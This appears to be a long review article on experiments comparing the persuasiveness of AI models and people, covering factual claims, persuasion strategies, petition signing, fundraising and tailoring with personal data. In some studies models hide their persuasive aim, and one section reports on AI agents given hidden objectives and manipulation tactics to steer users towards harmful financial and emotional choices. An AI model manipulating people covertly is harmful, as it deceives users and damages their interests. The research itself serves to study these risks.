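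Whether the constrained comparison is fairer depends on the question. The unconstrained result is more useful for choosing between a chatbot and a debater for a text campaign, because models don't have to wait 92 seconds outside the laboratory. The constrained result is more useful for explaining the models' lead. It suggests that models are not better than top debaters at writing a single short message.

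### The case for claims

Throughput is only a partial explanation, because 294 words could contain anything. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims in those words is what matters. An automated system extracted the fact-checkable claims from every message and searched the web for evidence on each. The counts include both true and false claims.

The most direct of the four pieces of evidence offered is that persuasion fell when the constraint cut the models' claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

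Studies 1 and 2 give 13 averages, one for each human group or version of an AI persuader. Those that made more claims generally had larger effects. A straight line relating effect to the logarithm of the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation among the averages (R² = 0.89). On this line, going from five claims to ten adds as much as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim adds less than the one before.

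They also ran a regression on the separate conversations to see whether claims could account for the difference between models and people. In simplified form, it was:

attitude afterwards = *a* + *b* × log(claims) + *c* × (1 if the persuader is a person, 0 if not) + other terms

The other terms include prior attitude and the issue. If models had some advantage apart from their claims, *c* would be clearly negative, because people would persuade less than models even when they made the same number of claims. The estimate was −0.9 without the constrained models and 1.4 with them, and neither was clearly different from zero.

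The persuadees' ratings of their partners are the last piece of evidence. People who had talked to a constrained model rated both its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower than people who had talked to an unconstrained one. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the chat were only six or seven points lower. They also rated the constrained models as 7.5 points more human, so seeming less human can't be why the models lost their lead.

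In their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues cautiously describe the results as consistent with factual claims accounting for much of the models' advantage. The team's short summary of the research, in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, is less cautious. It presents the rapid delivery of facts as the established reason for the advantage and recommends human speed and length as a limit that AI companies or regulators could adopt. The randomized result supports this recommendation, since the limit reduced persuasion, but it is much less certain that the rapid delivery of facts explains the advantage.

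### Where the case is weak

The constraint reduced length, speed and factual claims together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A persuadee who waits a minute and a half for two or three sentences could lose interest whatever the sentences contain. To separate delay from length, researchers would need two more versions of the model, one that writes long messages slowly and one that writes short messages immediately. To separate length from claims, they would also need a version that writes 294 words with few factual claims.

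The R² of 0.89 across the 13 averages is also weaker evidence than it seems. Averaging over hundreds of conversations removes nearly all the variation between individuals, so a line can fit the averages closely even when the number of claims poorly predicts the outcome of any one conversation. The groups that made the most claims also wrote the most words and replied fastest, so word count might well give a similar fit. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the line fits just as well among the human groups alone, but Studies 1 and 2 had only four such groups. With four points, two unrelated quantities will produce an R² of 0.89 or more about 6% of the time.

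The regression uses separate conversations, but the number of claims in each was not randomly assigned. As with word count in the quiz experiment, part of the apparent effect of claims could come from curious persuadees prompting the persuader to say more. When the constrained models are left out, the remaining models average about 37 claims and the debaters three to five, so few model conversations have a claim count similar to a debater's. The regression then relies heavily on the assumption that the logarithmic curve has the right shape between the two groups.

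The constrained models tied with the coached debaters on persuasion, even though they made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters made between four and five, in messages of similar length. That result is hard to explain if the number of claims decides how persuasive someone is.

In Study 1, the models made about 12 times as many claims as the debaters and led by 6.0 points. That is roughly 1.7 points for each doubling in the number of claims.

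| Comparison | Ratio of claims | Difference expected (pp) | Difference found (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debaters after coaching, against before | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unconstrained models, against constrained | 3.1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Constrained models, against coached debaters | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The coaching result is what the claims explanation implies. The debaters added so few claims that they could expect to gain only about one point, and the experiment was too small to distinguish that from zero. However, the constraint reduced the models' persuasiveness more than the lost claims would suggest, and their remaining lead in claims over the debaters gave them no persuasive advantage. Similarly, in the regression that includes the constrained models, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models at the same number of claims, although the range just includes zero.

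These calculations start from rounded averages, so they are only rough evidence. Still, it seems likely that the constraint made the models less persuasive in some way besides removing claims, that skilled debaters persuade more with each claim than models do, or both. A model that has to fit several facts into 55 words has little room to explain why they matter.

### What happens when researchers change the number of claims

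The 2025 experiments come closer to a direct test because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models' instructions. According to the technology news site The Decoder, models told to use the information strategy made more claims and were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction to persuade. The site also reports that each additional claim was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points, and that claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in how persuasive the models were, and 75% among models from the leading companies.

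The expert-persuader experiments don't fit a constant effect of 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, removing about 25 claims through the constraint should have reduced the models' effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. One likely reason is that additional claims have diminishing returns. The 2025 instructions also changed more than the number of claims.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) randomized message length separately from the use of evidence. They had 1,290 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it. The study had no human persuaders. With the standard instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

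One group talked to a version that had to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This cut the words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and the claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points, so the shorter replies worked at least as well as the longer ones in this sample. Another group talked to a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

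Removing nearly all the evidence seems to make a large difference, while removing a third of the claims may make none. This fits diminishing returns better than a steady gain per claim. At 1.7 points per doubling, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce persuasion by only about one point, and Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. The brief version also wrote nearly 200 words per message, almost four times as many as the constrained models in Study 2. The result shows that a model can be fairly brief without losing persuasiveness, but not that it can be as brief as a person typing in a chat window.

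In a second study, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to each participant's belief. This message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (range 58% to 101%).

Newer models also appear to make more claims, though counts from different studies can't be compared reliably. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments and argued for 60 of the same positions. It made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier work. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the two studies differed in other ways, and automated counts can depend on the system that does the counting. The chatbot's median conversation had seven claims, compared with 37 in the expert-persuader experiments.

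### Three ways in which more claims could persuade

Even if claims do cause persuasion, it isn't clear how. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Each claim might give the persuadee a little more reason to agree. Most claims might instead have no effect, but making many of them raises the chance that one will answer the persuadee's particular doubt. Or the persuadee might not weigh the claims at all, and take their number as a sign that the persuader is well informed.

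The averages fit all three possibilities, because each can produce a curve that rises and then flattens. With the lucky hit, for example, if each claim has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That is 14% for three claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37, so the first 12 claims add about as much as the next 25.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring agreement after every message. If each claim adds a little, agreement should climb in small steps. If one claim produces most of the change, most persuadees should barely move until a single message shifts them a long way, and that message should differ from person to person. In that case, a persuader who first asks what troubles the persuadee about the policy, and then answers that worry with one good fact, should do nearly as well as one who lists 30 facts. Costello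 and colleagues suggest that, for conspiracy beliefs, the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount, and they propose experiments that vary the amount of evidence independently of how specific it is and how well it fits the person.

If the number of claims persuades people regardless of content, weak or irrelevant claims should work almost as well as strong ones. Researchers could test this by padding a short case with irrelevant facts, such as the year Parliament passed an unrelated law. They could also ask people afterwards which claims they remembered. If people changed their views a lot but could not recall a single relevant fact, that would be good evidence that the number of claims had persuaded them. The models' lead is larger among people who know less about an issue, but this could be because they have more to learn, because they are less able to tell a strong claim from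 a weak one, or both.

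## Do emotion, stories and rapport persuade better than facts?

When a language model tries to change someone's attitude, facts about the issue work better than stories, moral appeals or attentive listening, though the differences are fairly small. Facts don't have this advantage when the model is trying to get someone to sign a petition. There is less evidence on human persuaders, because the experiments that compare people with models let the people choose their own approach.

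### Eight strategies assigned at random

The best comparison comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who randomly gave the model one of eight prompts in each persuasive conversation. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven each added a strategy:

- Information: present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
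- Moral reframing: tie the position to moral values that the persuadee already holds. A model might present a climate policy to a patriotic voter as a way of protecting the country's landscape.
- Deep canvassing: first draw out the persuadee's views and listen to them, and only then argue.
- Norms: show that other people agree with the position, especially people who are like the persuadee or matter to them.
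- Debate: combine rhetorical techniques that the researchers collected from debates in the British Parliament.
- Mega: read descriptions of all these strategies and use any of them, or none.

The people being persuaded knew from the consent form that they might talk to an AI. They could leave after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The table compares each prompt with the basic one. The figures for all experiments are uncertain by about half a point either way. The third experiment used only large commercial models (GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o).

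| Prompt | Difference from basic prompt, all experiments (pp) | Difference from basic prompt, third experiment (pp) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mega | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
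| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The basic prompt moved attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and even deep canvassing, the weakest strategy, moved them by nearly seven. Having the conversation therefore mattered more than the choice of strategy, since the best strategy added less than four points over the worst.

Storytelling persuaded people about as well as the basic prompt, which doesn't specify a strategy. Models given no strategy tend to explain and reason, so stories were probably about as persuasive as a model's usual arguments.

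Information led in three of the four sets of conversations. In the first set, which mostly used open-source models, the debate prompt was slightly ahead (2.0 points above the basic prompt, compared with 1.4 for information), though chance could explain the gap.

### Why information came first

The obvious explanation is that the information prompt produced the most fact-checkable claims, about five times as many as the basic prompt in the third experiment. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but its uncertainty range is 0.09 to 0.99, so the link could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. Persuadees' ratings of how informative the conversation was correlated more strongly with persuasion, at 0.90 (range 0.55 to 1.00).

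The norms prompt doesn't fit this explanation well. In the third experiment, it produced about 12 claims per conversation, almost as many as the debate and mega prompts, but did two to three points worse. It even did slightly worse than the basic prompt, which produced only four claims. Its claims may have been less persuasive because of their subject. A figure for how many people support a policy can be checked, but it gives the persuadee no reason to think the policy would work.

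Deep canvassing and moral reframing produced only about two claims per conversation. A model that starts by asking questions also uses up turns before it begins to argue, and some persuadees may have left before it had argued much. The shortfall was largest in the third experiment, possibly because the most capable models more faithfully follow an instruction to listen, while weaker models soon go back to arguing.

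Models may also be badly suited to these strategies. A model has no personal experiences, so any story it tells has to be someone else's or invented. A canvasser who listens gives up time for the other person, and people may not value a program's attention in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that people may see AI as less empathic. They stress that their results show only that these strategies worked less well as the models carried them out, not that they are less effective in general.

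In the expert-persuader experiments, where every model used the information strategy, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of the persuadees who opposed a position at the start supported it after talking to a model. Among those who talked to people, between 24% and 34% did, depending on the group of persuaders. The models won over opponents with facts, although they also wrote far more than the people did. These results are hard to reconcile with some theories of political persuasion, which hold that people defend the views of their own side, so facts do little to change an opponent's mind and a persuader needs to appeal to the opponent's identity or values instead.

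### People who relied on stories and listening

Human persuaders in the expert-persuader experiments said that storytelling, appeals to the partner's values, or asking questions and listening had played a bigger part than facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, although such strategies might work better for people than for models if models are bad at telling stories and building rapport. The models' lead over these conversations was 6.0 pp (range 4.4 to 7.6), about the same as their lead over human persuaders in general.

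This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison for several reasons:

- The figures depend on how the persuaders described their own conversations. Someone who told one moving story and gave three facts might remember mainly the story.
- People could adapt to their partner. If they turned to listening when a partner resisted their arguments, listening would look less effective than it is.
- The fact-led conversations probably didn't contain many facts, since even the debaters made far fewer claims than the models. The comparison is therefore between a few facts and fewer facts, and it can't show what would happen if a person could supply 30.

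The evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, field experiments have shown that canvassers can durably change political attitudes through long personal conversations. But those conversations combine listening, stories and argument, so it is unclear which part matters. They also cite a more direct test, in which adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. This suggests that having a machine as the persuader wasn't the only reason deep canvassing did poorly in the 2025 experiments.

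A fair test would randomly assign skilled people to tell stories, listen or give facts, and would do the same with a model. Without such a test, the data show only that people who said they relied on stories and rapport were still less persuasive than the models.

### Getting people to act

All of these results concern people's stated opinions. Campaigners and charities usually want people to act, and a strategy that changes opinions may not persuade anyone to sign a petition.

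In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs on farms and the right of asylum seekers to work. Their two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. Each person talked with a model for about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the person to sign a petition without revealing that aim, except in the control group, where the conversation was about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

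Signing took some effort. After agreeing to sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, accept future emails from the organization behind the petition and click a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

In the first study, with 8,000 people in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The effects on money were smaller. People donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4, and they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep the money they had raised going to the petition's sponsor when they could switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. They also clicked about two more times in a dull task that earned the sponsor 3p per click, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

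The first study compared prompts that told the model to give information about the petition's issue with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The information prompts shifted attitudes much more, raising support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. The two had similar effects on signing, at about 12 and 13 points.

For the second study, with 9,950 people in March 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues chose strategies for producing action and again assigned them at random:

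- Emotional activation uses vivid images, the viewpoint of those affected and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage.
- Implementation intentions are concrete plans for when, where and how to act.
- Identity labeling describes the persuadee as someone who acts on their values.
- Commitment escalation leads the persuadee from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge.
- Anticipated regret asks the persuadee to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
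- Issue information gives facts and expert findings about the problem.
- Impact information, which the researchers call "impact efficacy", gives concrete evidence of what one person's action achieves.
- The combined prompt describes all seven and lets the model choose.

All eight strategies raised signing, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. The combined prompt did best (23.7 points), followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Issue information came last at 16.2, even though it was among the best strategies for changing attitudes. The other four, including emotional activation, must have averaged about 19 points, and none can have exceeded 20.6. Emotional activation therefore beat issue information by at most 4.4 points.

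With roughly 1,000 people per strategy, two equally good strategies could differ by about four points by chance. The 7.5-point gap between the combined prompt and issue information is too large for that, but most of the other gaps are not. The data therefore support the claim that issue facts lose their advantage when the goal is a signature, but they are much weaker evidence for any ranking of the other techniques. They don't show that facts fail, since a 16-point effect is still large. They also don't show that emotion works better than every kind of information, because impact information consists of facts too, about the act of signing instead of the problem.

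### Why attitudes and actions could respond differently

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on action, and they describe the two as uncorrelated. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

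Eight data points are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.18 across so few points runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing were also all fairly similar, which makes a correlation with them harder to find.

Other results are better evidence. In both studies, prompts under which people felt they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between feeling informed and the effect on signing the petition were slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero. Attitudes also changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did.

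This second pattern may be because supporters who haven't signed already accept the case, so another fact about the problem changes little. They may need a reason to act now, or just a request. An opponent needs a reason to agree before any request will have much effect. Political scientists make the same distinction between persuading people and mobilizing them.

The techniques may have differed so little because all the prompts included the instruction to get the person to sign. A few minutes of attention to the petition, followed by a request to sign it, may account for most of the effect, whatever the technique. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to using AI in this way may be getting people to talk to it.

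Neither study had human persuaders, so they can't show whether people are better at producing action than at changing attitudes.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth expert-persuader experiment did include people. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and chose a charity the firm knew well, Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers' pay and prizes were the same as in Study 3.

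Each persuadee had a text conversation with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or a model that discussed a nonpolitical topic. Conversations with the persuaders typically lasted five turns and ten minutes. Persuadees could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what a donation achieves for the charity, while the canvassers chose their own approach.

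| Persuader | Persuadees | Gain over control (pence per £1 bonus) | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

Claude's gain was about three times the canvassers', but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is uncertain. The difference of 14.7 pence between them is more certain (range 11.3 to 18.1) because it doesn't depend on the small control group of 341 people.

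Claude's partners were 6.0 percentage points more likely to donate, and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average. Larger donations account for most of the 14.7-pence overall difference. Donations were capped at £1, so the six-point rise in the share of donors could add at most about six pence.

Claude's effect was also much larger than the 4.9-point effect on donations in the first petition study, but the tasks were different. Claude asked for money, while the models in the petition study asked for a signature and any donation was a by-product.

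The experiment shows that a model relying on facts can raise more than professional fundraisers do in a text chat, but not that the facts made the difference. Claude and the canvassers differed in strategy, speed, length and everything else about how they wrote. The researchers didn't test a version of Claude that told stories or appealed to pity, and they didn't slow Claude down as they had slowed the models in Study 2. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, which is not how most of them had learned to raise money.

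### What the ratings of technique can show

Hackenburg and colleagues had persuadees rate Claude and the canvassers on the seven techniques from the petition study. Claude scored higher on all seven, including emotional activation. The largest differences were in implementation intentions (15.0 points), commitment escalation (12.6) and impact information (10.3).

The higher ratings more likely reflect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every specific rating, than Claude actually using all seven techniques more in ten minutes of chat.

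The order of the differences also suggests that the ratings don't track technique closely. Impact information was the only technique that Claude's prompt asked for, so it should have shown the largest difference if they did, but it came third. This isn't conclusive, because fundraisers also explain what donations achieve, and the difference on that item would shrink if the canvassers did so.

Such ratings contain some information. In the second petition study, each strategy scored highest on the mechanism it was meant to activate, so persuadees could evidently tell an emotional conversation from one about planning. But those comparisons were between models with different prompts, and the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. When one persuader is much more successful than the other, a general impression can outweigh the differences between techniques in the ratings.

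On rapport, persuadees rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to, though a halo effect could have raised these scores too. The ratings don't suggest that professional canvassers keep any advantage in warmth when they communicate by text.

### Do manipulative tactics add anything?

The emotional strategies in the petition study were ones a charity might use openly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied tactics that few persuaders would admit to, such as guilt trips, false urgency and charm used for a hidden purpose.

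In one experiment, 233 people considered hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Harmful purchases included products the person didn't need and products that would make them dependent. Harmful responses to emotional problems included withdrawing and self-blame. People rated the options, discussed the decision with an AI agent, and then rated the options again.

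There were three kinds of agent. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a harmful option. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same kind of objective and a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Outcome | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective plus tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
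| Money: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden objective roughly doubled the rate of harmful shifts for money and tripled it for emotional problems. The list of tactics added nothing visible. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral agent on money, 35.8%, but the agents with hidden objectives are far above that as well.)

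Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated techniques. The experiment supports this, but it was too small to show that tactics make no difference. The published percentages imply that each group had only 37 to 41 people, who made three decisions each. Even if every decision were independent, the difference between the two manipulative agents would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, so the experiment would not have detected a tactic that added five points.

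Their analysis of changes in the ratings is no clearer. For decisions about money, preferences moved further from the neutral group's with the tactics than without them, but for emotional problems they moved less far. Hackenburg and colleagues could detect differences of half a point between strategies in the 2025 experiments because they had tens of thousands of participants.

It is also unclear how much the two manipulative agents differed. Even without a list of tactics, a model promoting a harmful option can flatter the user or stress how pleasant the option would be. The agent with the list mostly chose agreeable methods anyway. It stressed the pleasure of an option in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about money, and used guilt trips in 5.1% and 2.4%. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about guilt or pressure specifically.

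Those harsher tactics may even backfire. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, though they may not have caused the difference. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 28.9% of those who discussed money with the strategy-enhanced agent (about 11 people) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% (about five) for the agent that had only a hidden objective. These are too few people to be confident that the tactics revealed the agent's motive. Most people rated both agents as helpful.

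*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested exaggerated language in a more neutral task. 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, the last of which included exaggerated and manipulative wording. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but a more persuasive style didn't meaningfully change how many predictions people got right. Accuracy is an indirect measure of persuasion, because following the model more often helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. The paper also cites two earlier studies in which emotionally framed messages from models persuaded people less than logical ones, which agrees with the 2025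 experiments.

Neither of these experiments included a human persuader, so they can't show whether a person skilled at using flattery or guilt would do better with those tactics than a model does.

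## Does knowing personal details help models more than people?

Only two of the studies discussed here gave personal data to human persuaders as well as models, and neither clearly shows that models gain more from it. In the largest experiment, personal data added less than half a percentage point to what models achieved without it. It might still help models more than people, because a model can rewrite an argument for each of a million people at almost no cost, while a person has to read every profile and think of a way to use it.

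### What researchers mean by tailoring

Tailoring, also called personalization or microtargeting, means using personal data to adapt an argument to the person it is meant to persuade. Researchers usually put demographic facts such as age, education and political party into the model's prompt, but some use psychological traits instead. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to fit particular psychological profiles. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured how closely political advertisements matched a reader's openness to experience, a personality trait. In an experiment on Reddit, a model guessed users' traits from their old posts.

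A persuader can also adapt without personal data, by responding to what the other person says. A canvasser who hears that someone is worried about rent can talk about rent. In live-chat experiments, persuaders without personal data can do this, so the experiments measure only what the data adds beyond that.

### The GPT-4 debates

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the study of short debates on assigned topics. Its 2 × 2 × 3 design had 12 conditions:

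- The opponent was a person or GPT-4.
- The opponent did or did not receive the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
- The topic was one on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions.

Each condition had 50 debates, for a total of 600. There were 900 participants because each debate between people needed two. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to "astutely use" the data to find convincing arguments. In the debates between people that used data, only one person received it, and the researchers measured the effect on the other.

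Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. For those arguing in favor, the researchers subtracted the rating from 6, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. If someone argued for school uniforms and their agreement fell from 4 to 3, their score would rise from 2 to 3, one point towards the opponent.

| Comparison | Change in odds of higher agreement | Uncertainty range |
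| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with data, against a person without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data, against a person without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with data, against a person without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

Only GPT-4 with personal details was clearly more persuasive than a person without them. People did slightly worse when they had the details, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

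### Why 81.2% and 64.4% are the same result

The study also reports that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a person 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This is the 81.2% rise in the odds expressed as a probability.

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose, for simplicity, that participants either agree with their opponent afterwards or don't, and that 40% agree after debating a person. The odds of agreement are then 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.667. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.208, which corresponds to a probability of 1.208 ÷ 2.208, or about 55%, so about 15 more people in every hundred agree.

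Now pick one participant who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a person. The chance that only the first agrees is 0.547 × 0.6, or 0.328. The chance that only the second agrees is 0.453 × 0.4, or 0.181. In the remaining 49% of pairs, both agree or neither does, which is a tie. GPT-4's share of the pairs without a tie is 0.328 ÷ (0.328 + 0.181), or 64.4%. The 40% makes no difference to this result, which is always

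share = odds ratio ÷ (1 + odds ratio) = 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 64.4%

Applying the same formula to the uncertainty range for the odds gives a range of 56% to 72%. The formula is exact only when there are two possible answers. With five possible ratings and the comparison group spread evenly across them, the share would be about 62%.

The 64.4% is how often, when participants from different debates are compared, the one who faced GPT-4 ended up more convinced. It is not the share of debates GPT-4 won, and it does not mean the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", as Gizmodo reported. The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with data to a person without data, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents it as the gain from personalization.

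### How much of the effect came from the data

The last row of the table shows the effect of giving GPT-4 personal details, 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues first reported this difference as statistically significant, but they withdrew that claim because they had miscalculated the P value, which was 0.07 rather than 0.04. They now advise caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalization alone and say the experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

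They still conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. The data multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.49 and people's by 0.84, a ratio of about 1.8. A rough calculation from the published ranges puts that ratio between 1.0 and 3.1. A ratio of 1.0 would mean the data helped both equally, so this is barely suggestive evidence that it helped GPT-4 more.

The people given data were also at a disadvantage because they had to read it and decide how to use it within the four-minute opening, which the researchers list as a limitation. Robert West gives another explanation in *AI's new power of persuasion*, an article by EPFL, the Swiss university where several of the researchers worked. He argues that models should be better at using the data because they have learned from millions of online discussions which arguments tend to persuade. Both explanations could be right,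 and the experiment can't separate them.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data, since its writing style hardly changed. The researchers suspect that it raised different issues, but they haven't confirmed this.

Much of the measured advantage came from people moving further towards the side they had to argue when they debated another person. In an earlier version with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), those who debated a person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale, while those who debated GPT-4 with data moved 0.14 points towards it. The movement away from human opponents therefore makes up more than half of the 0.36-point difference. The researchers suggest that people partly persuade themselves when they write arguments for a side. This wouldn't happen in most of the other experiments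 here, because the persuadee doesn't have to defend an assigned position.

### A much larger test with three kinds of tailoring

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models more relevant information than age or education. They used it in three ways:

- In the prompt, the model received the persuadee's starting position on the issue, from 0 to 100, and a written explanation of it.
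- With fine-tuning, they trained the model further on conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- With a reward model, a second model used all these data to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade that person most, and the system sent the winner.

Across all methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment, compared with 2.3 for the information strategy.

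Tailoring works, but it made the models only about 5% more persuasive than they were without it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even an effect this small could matter across a whole population. They suggest it might be small because tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message. If the best argument for a policy is much the same for a retired teacher as for a young electrician, knowing which one is reading doesn't help much.

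### Earlier experiments with single messages

Before these experiments, most researchers had tested tailoring with one-off messages, and the results were mixed. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's personalized messages were more influential than its non-personalized ones. Simchon and colleagues had 440 people, and then another 804, rate ten political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it suited their level of openness.

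Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage from using personal details. They showed most of their 8,587 American participants a message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 wrote during the survey. Some messages drew on one to nine of the reader's real attributes, some on wrong ones, and some on none. They instructed GPT-4 not to mention the attributes in tailored messages, so readers wouldn't realize that it had information about them. The figures are differences in support from a control group that read no message.

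| Issue | Correct attributes (pp) | Wrong attributes (pp) | No attributes (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The generic message did better overall, though chance could explain the difference. On China and NATO, it beat the correctly tailored message by more than chance would easily explain. Each extra personal attribute given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

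Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, as one possible explanation, that GPT-4 represented the beliefs of particular groups only crudely. It might then have written for a stereotype that readers found unconvincing or off-putting. A message for "a Democrat" could easily leave out what a particular Democrat cares about.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, warned in a published letter against treating this result as proof that AI can't improve personalized persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model and one kind of prompt, and they expected that later work might find an advantage.

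### Giving human writers the same task

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared social media posts by people and GPT-4.5 that asked for donations to cancer research charities. The posts were up to 280 characters long, and the people did not have to write them under the time pressure of a live debate. Some posts were generic, and others were tailored to one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant then read six posts for six charities, including two written for people very different from them, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

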